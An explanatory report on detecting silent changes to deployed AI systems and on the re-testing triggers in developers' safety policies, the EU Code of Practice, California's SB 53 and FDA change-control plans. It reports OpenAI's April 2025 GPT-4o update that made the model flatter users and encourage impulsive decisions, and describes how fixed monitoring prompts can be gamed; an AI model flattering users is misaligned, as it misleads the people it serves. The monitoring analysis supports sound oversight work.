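The condition on elicitation may be the most useful. Anyone with access to the model can check it, and GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% would have met it. The first condition is harder to apply, because a new route to harm may be discovered only after someone has used it. Publishing a detailed list of routes could also help attackers, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge.

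Some safety reports already limit their claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models only within a specified scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside four large developers, gave an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. Such dates show which period the evidence describes, but not which later event should make readers stop relying on it.

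An expiry date alone would also be hard to choose. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is difficult to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months. An event such as a large jump in a model's score can make a claim out of date the day after publication, but a six-month expiry date would still treat the claim as current.

Someone still has to watch for the event. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors until April 2026. Anthropic didn't notice the gap for eleven months. A written condition that every user's chats pass through the filters would have failed on the first day, but it would have helped only if someone had been checking.

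## How can one tell that a deployed system has changed since it was tested?

Outsiders usually see only a model's name, and almost everything about the system can change while the name stays the same. Even developers, who have more information, can miss problems in their own systems. Anthropic overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months.

| Part of the system | A documented case |
| --- | --- |
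| Weights | OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made it flatter users |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran on X with altered instructions three times in 2025 |
| Routing | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in August 2025 |
| Default settings | Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort of Claude Code, its coding tool, in March 2026 |
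| Memory and tools | Claude Code began losing its earlier reasoning later that month |
| Safety filters | Anthropic's filters were off for contractors until April 2026 |
| Numerical precision | A compiler fault made some Claude models choose wrong words in August 2025 |
| The whole model | The hosting company Together AI replaced one Mistral model with another in January 2026 |

### What a dated version fixes

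Many companies sell dated versions of a model through an API, which lets other software use the model. A name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 implies that the model behind it will stay the same. In ChatGPT, by contrast, the model labeled "GPT-4o", with no date, received five major updates in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI seems to keep its API models stable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one company) every hour for over four months. It found 37 suspected changes, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which include the dated one above. Those 19 add up to only 6.9 years of observation, so their true rate could still be about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with an average of 0.86 across all providers. The study also counted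 only large shifts, so it may have missed smaller ones.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. The hosting companies Lambda and Nebius declined to give details when the researchers asked about earlier changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

A model version labelled with a date keeps, at best, the same weights. The company can still change its filters, servers or numerical precision. A product built on the model also adds its own prompt, tools and settings, so testing the dated version through the API does not test the product.

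### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and seemed to confirm it. On one test, which asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 did much worse in June than in March.

But all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. The update had changed how the model guessed, but this isn't evidence that it had lost an ability.

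Chen and colleagues' revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the new composites were much easier to identify than the critics'. They were drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of such composites end in an even digit or a 5. A program that checked only the last digit would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. The critics had excluded numbers with small factors to prevent shortcuts like this.

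The clearest change was in how GPT-4 followed instructions. In March, asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, the same instruction made almost no difference, and the average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to four. The June version also added explanatory text around its code. A programmer could delete the text in seconds, but software that ran the answers automatically would break. People who depend on a product therefore have reason to monitor its behaviour, even if its underlying ability is intact.

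Large shifts may not have been typical. *ChatLog* (2023) regularly asked ChatGPT the same questions from 21 benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues note that most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%.

### Changes that developers' own tests missed

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Results from OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In less than a week, people using "GPT-4o" had the old model, the new one, the new one with a patched system prompt, and then the old one again.

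Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that unintentionally changed Claude in August 2025. The first initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long inputs. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints led Anthropic to investigate.

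In the spring of 2026, Claude Code had quality problems that did not affect the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product. One was a new line in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing found no harm from it. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop in scores on one of them, and removed the line four days after its release. Another change caused a memory fault that affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a suite of short tasks would not have caught it.

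### Comparing a service with a reference

Outsiders can look for changes by comparing a service's answers with a reference sample. They can produce the reference themselves if the model's weights are public, but for a closed model they need answers saved from the same service on the day of the original test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. Their main version uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. The tester collects an average of ten answers per prompt from both the reference and the service, each up to 50 tokens long. The test then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token:

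D = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the service) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two service answers match in 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match in 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the systems were identical, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero. To check whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the systems probably differ.

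In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantisation, which saves money by storing a model's weights less precisely. The test was weak at detecting the mildest form of quantisation, which stores weights as 16-bit numbers.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that none of the nine companies saw the results before publication.

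A system's outputs can change without getting worse. On a coding benchmark, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their scores were.

Newer methods are much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, doing this every hour costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Chauvin and colleagues' method can detect a single step of further training, but only 23% of the endpoints they reached return these probabilities.

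Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. They search for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Even with randomness set to its minimum, an unchanged model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that it always gives the same one. They monitored 53 endpoints, mostly cheap ones, for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One was Together AI's replacement of a Mistral model, which is good evidence that the method works because the company had listed the replacement in its public changelog.

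Some providers may try to avoid detection, for example by substituting another model on only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for such providers that uses prompts resembling ordinary traffic. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers and found that the answers from one reseller's "GPT-5" to mathematics and science questions differed statistically from the official model's. The paper warns that passing does not prove that a service supplies the model it claims, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for similar intermediaries.

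### How large a sentinel set needs to be

These methods also detect harmless changes, so testers still have to find out whether the system got worse. One way is to regularly rerun a sentinel set, a small, fixed group of test items.

The set can't be too small. Suppose a system scored 90% at launch and its owner wants to detect a fall to 85%. The owner accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. If the two runs use different items, each needs:

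n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 683

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term is the chance variation in the two scores, and 0.05 is the fall in score. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so about 690 items per run is a safe figure.

Running the same items both times can reduce this number, because only the items whose result changes then matter. The saving depends on how many there are:

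| Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Items needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 2% | about 280 |
| 10% | 5% | about 470 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | about 690 |

In the last row, the two runs are no more alike than if they had used different items, so reusing the items saves nothing. Models often give different answers to the same question, so the owner should run the set several times at launch to learn how many results change by chance.

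*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact version of this paired comparison, known as McNemar's test. Suppose a system's answers to 26 of 280 items change, 20 from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. If the system had not got worse, a change for the worse would be no more likely than a change for the better. The chance of 20 or more of the 26 changes being for the worse would then be at most about 0.5%, so the fall in accuracy is probably real.

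Faults that affect few requests are almost impossible to detect this way. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, a 90% score would have dropped only to 89.3%, even if every misrouted request had failed. Detecting that drop would have taken about 28,000 items in each of two independent runs. When misrouting peaked at 16%, about 100 items per run would have been enough. The number of items actually needed would be higher in both cases, because many misrouted requests probably still got good answers.

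### Checking every day without constant false alarms

An owner who checks the system daily at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰), if the checks are independent. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a common monitoring method that repeats a test every time a new result arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

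The owner could use a stricter level each day, but would then miss small, lasting falls. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by adding up small shortfalls over time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper on quality control by E. S. Page. For a falling score, the rule is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + μ − xₜ − K)

Here μ is the normal score, xₜ is today's score and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero and can't go below it, so high scores from long ago can't offset a recent decline. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit H.

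For a set of 100 items with a usual score of 90%, the day-to-day standard deviation is at most about three points. To detect a five-point fall, the owner might set K to 2.5 (half the fall) and H to 9.

| Day | Score | Calculation | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91 | 0 + 90 − 91 − 2.5 = −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | 0 + 90 − 88 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 86 | 0 + 90 − 86 − 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 85 | 1.5 + 90 − 85 − 2.5 | 4.0 |
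| 5 | 87 | 4.0 + 90 − 87 − 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 85 | 4.5 + 90 − 85 − 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 85 | 7.0 + 90 − 85 − 2.5 | 9.5 (alarm) |

None of these scores would have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, which requires a score of 84 or lower, but the chart raises an alarm on the fifth day of the decline.

The owner chooses K and H based on the average run length, which is the average number of checks before an alarm. According to the statistics software company SAS, the run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. By a standard approximation, the settings above give a false alarm about once every two years and detect a lasting five-point fall in about four days. Raising H to 12 makes false alarms several times rarer and adds about a day to detection.

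A CUSUM chart will still raise a false alarm eventually. Li uses a method that limits the chance of ever raising one. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and, with each new result, bets that the score has fallen. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence of a fall at the 5% level, however often anyone checks. In Li's experiments, a method closely related to the CUSUM chart detected one real change 8% of the time, while the betting method detected it in all 60 runs. Li designed both the betting method and the comparison, so an independent trial would be useful.

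That change was in the AI model that graded the answers. To tell a changed grader from a worse product, Li regularly has the grader rescore a set of old answers that people have already scored. The answers and the human scores stay the same, so if the grader's scores shift, the grader must have changed.

### What a sentinel set misses

A sentinel set can't reveal changes in abilities or behaviour that it doesn't test. OpenAI could have run a thousand mathematics questions a day in April 2025 without noticing the flattery. An update could give a model a dangerous new ability while its sentinel score stays at 90%. A provider that recognises the fixed prompts could even keep using the old model to answer only those prompts.

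Reviewers can cover some of these gaps by reading a random sample of real conversations, including long sessions and requests nobody thought to test. But a problem that doesn't appear in 300 conversations could still affect up to about 1% of all conversations. Privacy rules also limit what reviewers can read, which slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025. And scores on real conversations can fall because users have started asking harder questions. A change in users' requests becomes a more likely explanation if the sentinel score stays steady.

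User complaints were an important warning in both Claude cases, but Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. Users may also become more critical as they discover a model's limits, which is one proposed explanation for the complaints about GPT-4 in 2023. A cluster of similar complaints is a good reason to run a larger test immediately.

Incident reports also help people interpret tests they have already run. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of that year's faults, has dated updates and links to the full account. The routing fix was not complete on Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September, so anyone who tested Sonnet 4 between 5 August and that date should consider retesting.

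## What do companies and laws require about testing again?

Safety policies and laws set triggers for testing an AI system again. A trigger is a date, an amount of change or an event that requires new tests.

A calendar trigger sets a deadline for the next test, such as six months after the last one. Outsiders can easily check whether a company met the deadline, but it stays the same however much the system has changed. A change trigger requires a new test once the system has changed by a set amount, such as a sixfold gain in performance. This brings the next test sooner when progress speeds up, provided that someone can measure the change. An event trigger requires a new test after a particular event, such as a new release, a new tool or a serious incident. It can prompt a test immediately, but only if someone notices the event and agrees that it counts.

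### Company policies in December 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of 12 developers in December 2025 and found that nine included rules on when to test. It listed none for Cohere, xAI or NVIDIA. Anthropic and Google have since issued new versions, and OpenAI has added a second document.

The current rules in the table below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as the latest. The April version of Google's framework was probably still in force in October, when Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), because the report uses a type of capability level introduced in that version. The rules for Microsoft, Naver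 and Amazon are the ones METR recorded in December 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

| Company | Calendar | Amount of change | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months | No figure | Releasing a "significantly more capable" model, or concluding that an internal model poses much greater risks |
| OpenAI | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | No figure | A new frontier model, or anything that "materially" undermines the safety case |
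| Google | None in its rules on risk assessment | A "material" gain in performance that could undermine the safety case | First outside release of a new frontier model |
| Microsoft (2025) | A screening test at least every six months | None recorded | Before release, and during and after the main training run |
| Naver (2025) | Every three months, as a goal | A sixfold gain in performance | None recorded |
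| Amazon (2025) | None recorded | None recorded | A major update that could improve a model's abilities |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, is the only one in the table that gives a number for how much change should prompt a new test. Its policy suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance, because larger systems usually perform better. The three-month goal applies only to the risk of losing control of an AI system.

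Microsoft's six-month screening covers models that nobody has retrained, and its stated purpose is to catch gains from better tools and further fine-tuning. Amazon's rule applies only when Amazon updates a model, so it would miss a case like Project Naptime, in which outsiders found a much better way to use an unchanged GPT-4 Turbo.

Two smaller developers tied their rules to benchmarks, and these rules can go out of date along with the benchmarks. Magic, one of the two, builds coding models and promised to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench. That threshold is sensible because a benchmark is most informative about models that score around 50%. But once one model has crossed it, later models need a different trigger.

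G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, compares its models with other companies' models on public benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower than an outside model that is "definitively below" a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is also below the threshold. As the leading models improve, fewer of them can serve as the safe reference. Leaked benchmark answers could also raise the reference model's score, which would make a more capable G42 model look weaker than it is.

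### Why Anthropic dropped its numbers

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months. A year later, the company reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished the latest round three days late. Its staff had used the extra days to improve elicitation, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026). Anthropic then extended the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush.

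The reason is good, because a test done on time but with weak elicitation can miss a dangerous ability. But doubling the interval was a large response to a three-day delay. Anthropic could have kept the three-month deadline for a quick check and allowed more time for the full test.

The next rule, which METR recorded from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, required Anthropic to fully assess a model if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model fully assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary, although the official in charge of the policy could still order it.

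Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing power, and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic's current policy uses this as an example of a year's progress. At that rate, a fourfold trigger would come round about every 7.6 months:

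12 × ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 7.6

The same policy describes a doubled rate of progress as two years' growth in one year, or 81-fold. At that rate, progress would reach the fourfold trigger every 3.8 months, while a six-month deadline would stay the same.

This is an advantage of change triggers, but effective compute is hard to measure. A developer can count the computing power it used, but has to estimate how much its methods have improved. Outsiders can't check that estimate without the company's records. Improvements made after training, such as a better harness, were even harder to include. Anthropic had no metric for them, so the second half of the rule used calendar time. A fourfold increase in effective compute may also improve some abilities more than others, and some abilities jump suddenly, as AISI's Zero Energy test showed.

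Anthropic had a similar problem with its safety buffer. An earlier version of its policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model well below a danger threshold would stay below it until the next test. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It relied on rough predictions instead.

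In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the fourfold rule with regular Risk Reports. It said the main reason for the wider rewrite was competition, since a company that paused alone might leave the field to less careful rivals. That explains why Anthropic made some of its safety measures conditional, but the change in the timing of tests is better explained by its statement that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had written that ruling out that a model had crossed one threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

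### What Anthropic's Risk Reports cover

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly released models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. They also cover internal models that pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports. Each report gives the results of ability and alignment tests and describes the safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that these reports go further than system cards, the documents that accompany individual models, because they also assess the overall level of risk.

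Anthropic can publish a new report without testing every model again, because the policy allows it to analyse similar models together. In the August report's section on misalignment, Anthropic focused on Mythos 5 and a model it calls "Model 2", and covered all the others in about a page. This is reasonable if the others are weaker versions of the same design, but the report's date doesn't show when an older model was last tested.

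Risk Reports can also leave a new model uncovered for months. The August report came out 30 days after its cut-off date of 15 July. If the next one comes out six months later, a model released on 16 July will have been in use for almost seven months before a report covers it.

Anthropic has two extra rules for urgent cases. It will publish an analysis of any newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. For internal models, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks, so a slow decision delays the deadline. Counting from the first day of large-scale internal use would prevent that delay, and a company can easily record that date.

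The policy also requires Anthropic to maintain the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes to them. This usefully supplements rules about model ability, because a safeguard can fail even when the model hasn't changed.

### What counts as a "material" change?

Google's conditions for reassessing a model used to be broader. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google promised another risk assessment whenever a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. It said such a change might undermine the reasons for considering the model safe.

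In April 2026 Google turned that explanation into a second condition. It now reassesses a later version only if the model has improved materially and Google believes the improvement could "materially undermine" the case for the model's safety. Google can therefore skip the full reassessment of a much better model if it judges the improvement harmless. This saves work when a model has only become better at, say, translating poetry. But Google has to make that judgment before running the full assessment that would best inform it.

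Google makes this judgement in stages. After each round of post-training (further training after the main run), it compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, using facts such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It may then run a light version of its "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangers. If these leave the safety case in doubt, it runs the full assessment.

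The first stage works only if the general benchmarks are not saturated. Otherwise the check could miss the change it should detect, so Google would need to keep replacing its general benchmarks even if it never changed its danger tests.

Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn of a dangerous ability before the next full assessment. It may test more often, or move these thresholds, if progress is fast enough to use up the safety margin. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may also move the threshold as part of its response, as long as it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the dangerous level. This can be reasonable if the original threshold was too sensitive, but outsiders would find the change easier to trust if Google published the old and new thresholds with its reasons.

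OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to events. According to METR's survey, it covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that is a substantial advance, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. It also covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. OpenAI has kept these rules alongside its newer framework, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In announcing the newer framework in May, OpenAI (2026) called the earlier one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

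OpenAI's examples make "material" somewhat clearer. The company would update its report on a model if further training materially changed the model's abilities, if a new use or connection to OpenAI's other systems materially increased the risk, or if a serious incident occurred. The serious incident is the easiest example to apply because the other two use "materially" to explain "material".

### The EU Code of Practice

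Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety rules cover models that could pose "systemic" risks, such as helping with large cyberattacks. The code combines all three kinds of trigger for testing again.

Companies that sign the Code agree to run light tests at suitable points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, the amount of computing used in training or in answering requests, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model and what it can do. The light tests may be automatic and don't have to meet the Code's full standards. Companies also monitor their models after release and take serious incidents into account. If the tests, monitoring or incidents raise concern, they widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

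A company must also do a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". It then updates its Model Report, the document that sets out this case. For its most capable models, it sends the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

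It is sensible to run light tests often and full tests only where necessary, but a light test that wrongly finds no change can prevent the full test from happening. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation in full tests but not in light ones, so a light test might use a poor harness, as the early tests of GPT-4 Turbo did, and miss a change. Companies could reduce this risk by occasionally running both tests on the same model, whatever the light one finds.

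The Code allows exceptions to the six-month update, and OpenAI applies them in its framework. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it judges the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's definition.

The exception for unchanged abilities seems to conflict with another part of the same framework, where OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model can do because elicitation methods keep improving. OpenAI therefore can't be sure that a model's usable abilities are the same six months later without testing them again with current methods. The exception for an upcoming release could also leave the older model without an update, although many customers may go on using it. It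 would help to make the update due if the new model hasn't appeared after a month.

OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety might no longer hold. These are close to the expiry conditions that would make safety tests easier to interpret. OpenAI's framework doesn't list them for any model. If OpenAI published at least the ones that are harmless to disclose, customers and outside testers could notice when one is met.

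### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The main event that triggers duties under the law is a model's release. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

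The law requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Public release rules don't cover this stage, and a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it to customers, or may never release it.

The three-month rule requires a summary of "any assessment" but doesn't require a new assessment every three months, so a company that ran no new tests in a quarter might have nothing new to summarise. The company can also choose "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the Office in writing, and the wording METR quotes includes no maximum interval.

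The duty to follow a published framework may matter more than the dates in the law, because it can make a company's own promises enforceable. Whether a promise is enforceable can depend on which document it is in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and says it addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. Missing the six-month deadline for a Risk Report would therefore break Anthropic's public promise, but probably wouldn't by itself break California law.

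The law also gives companies some room to define its terms. SB 53 applies to a "substantially modified" model, and Google's framework explains how Google decides whether "a substantial modification has been made". Google uses the two-part test from April, which depends partly on whether Google itself believes the safety case still holds. If California accepts that reading, Google could improve a model considerably without having to publish new summaries, but a court or regulator might read the law differently.

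### Medical devices and prescriptions

American medical regulation has a more precise way to handle updates. Manufacturers normally need new permission to make a significant change to a medical device, which is awkward for AI software that could improve every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

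FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 describes a three-part plan for making changes to AI software. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, any retraining, the performance the new version must reach, and how users will get the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

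A manufacturer might want to retrain its software for detecting bleeding in brain scans every few months so that it works with new scanners. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of 1,000 scans that the developers never use for training, and to do no worse than the old version on scans from older machines. Updates that meet both requirements can go to hospitals. The plan doesn't cover updates that fail either one, or that make the software look for tumours as well.

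This largely solves the problem of the word "material", because the regulator and the company agree on the permitted changes and the test before anyone knows the result. The company can't decide afterwards that a poor score was unimportant. The fixed set of scans can still go out of date if hospitals start to see different patients, so a plan should say when to renew the scans.

Developers of general AI models could copy only part of this approach. Brain-scan software does one task and has an agreed measure of success, but a general model has many uses, and nobody can list every ability that an update might add. A plan could still cover the changes developers know they will make, such as a larger token budget, a new memory feature or access for a new group of users. For each change, the developer could name the tests to rerun and the scores at which it would stop the launch.

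A regulator could also allow less human review of an AI system as evidence builds up. For example, a permit for an AI that prescribes acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit might set three stages of review.

| Patients | Review by a physician |
| --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

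The trigger is the number of patients, which is easy to count and rises as evidence accumulates. If physicians find no unsafe prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate of unsafe prescriptions could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without a problem, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. These limits seem reasonable for acne creams, but they would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

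How quickly the final stage finds a new fault depends on the size of the weekly sample. If the sample contains 20 prescriptions and the fault affects one prescription in 100, the chance of seeing at least one faulty prescription is about 18% in any one week and about 91% over 12 weeks. A weekly sample can therefore take months to find a lasting fault.

Evidence from the first 500 patients also applies only to the system that treated them. If the company replaced the underlying model at patient 600, the earlier reviews would be much weaker evidence about the new one. The safest rule would be to restart the count after any change of model and to return to full review, at least briefly, after smaller changes, such as new instructions or a treatment added to the list.

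### Who decides, and who checks

At most AI companies, the people who decide whether a trigger applies work for the company that would have to act on it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. At OpenAI, the chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision after advice from an internal safety group.

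The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* approves of several changes in Google's April version but calls its new governance section thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's rules for outside review have the same weakness. The policy requires a full review only if a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits information important to judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The requirement therefore depends on Anthropic's own finding about the model, although an outside opinion would be most useful when that finding is disputed.

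The August report shows that such disputes happen, since METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data, so METR could examine the claims more closely than a reader of the public report could. But METR published its two reviews 67 and 83 days after the report. For compulsory reviews, Anthropic's policy asks outsiders to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, which would be a better pace for models that may soon have successors.

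There is little public evidence on whether companies follow their rules, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has met its new deadline so far, as its August report came out within six months of the rule taking effect on 24 February 2026. Outsiders can check this because the rule sets a deadline and Anthropic publishes the reports. They can't check as easily whether a company sent California a summary on time or gave the EU's AI Office an updated Model Report, because neither document has to be public in full.

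Anthropic's 2024 review is more informative because it also covered the quality of the tests. Some lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that this posed little risk and began to track such gaps. Checking only the dates would have revealed a three-day delay but not this more serious problem. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

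## How could a re-testing schedule be calculated?

The three- and six-month intervals in company policies and laws are round numbers. A calculated interval would depend on how fast the tested ability is growing and how much growth is acceptable between tests.

The 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues is a reasonable starting point for the best models. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

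| Months since the last test | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 | 3.2-fold |
| 12 | 10-fold |

These figures describe successive frontier models. A model with fixed weights won't become ten times as capable in a year, because what people can do with it changes only when they find better ways to elicit its abilities, give it new tools or put it to a new use. A developer that releases a model every few months therefore needs to use a different growth rate from a company that stays on one fixed version.

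### A margin rule

If testers have set a danger threshold, they can test again before the models are likely to reach it:

Time to next test = (distance to the threshold − allowance for elicitation − allowance for measurement error) ÷ rate of growth

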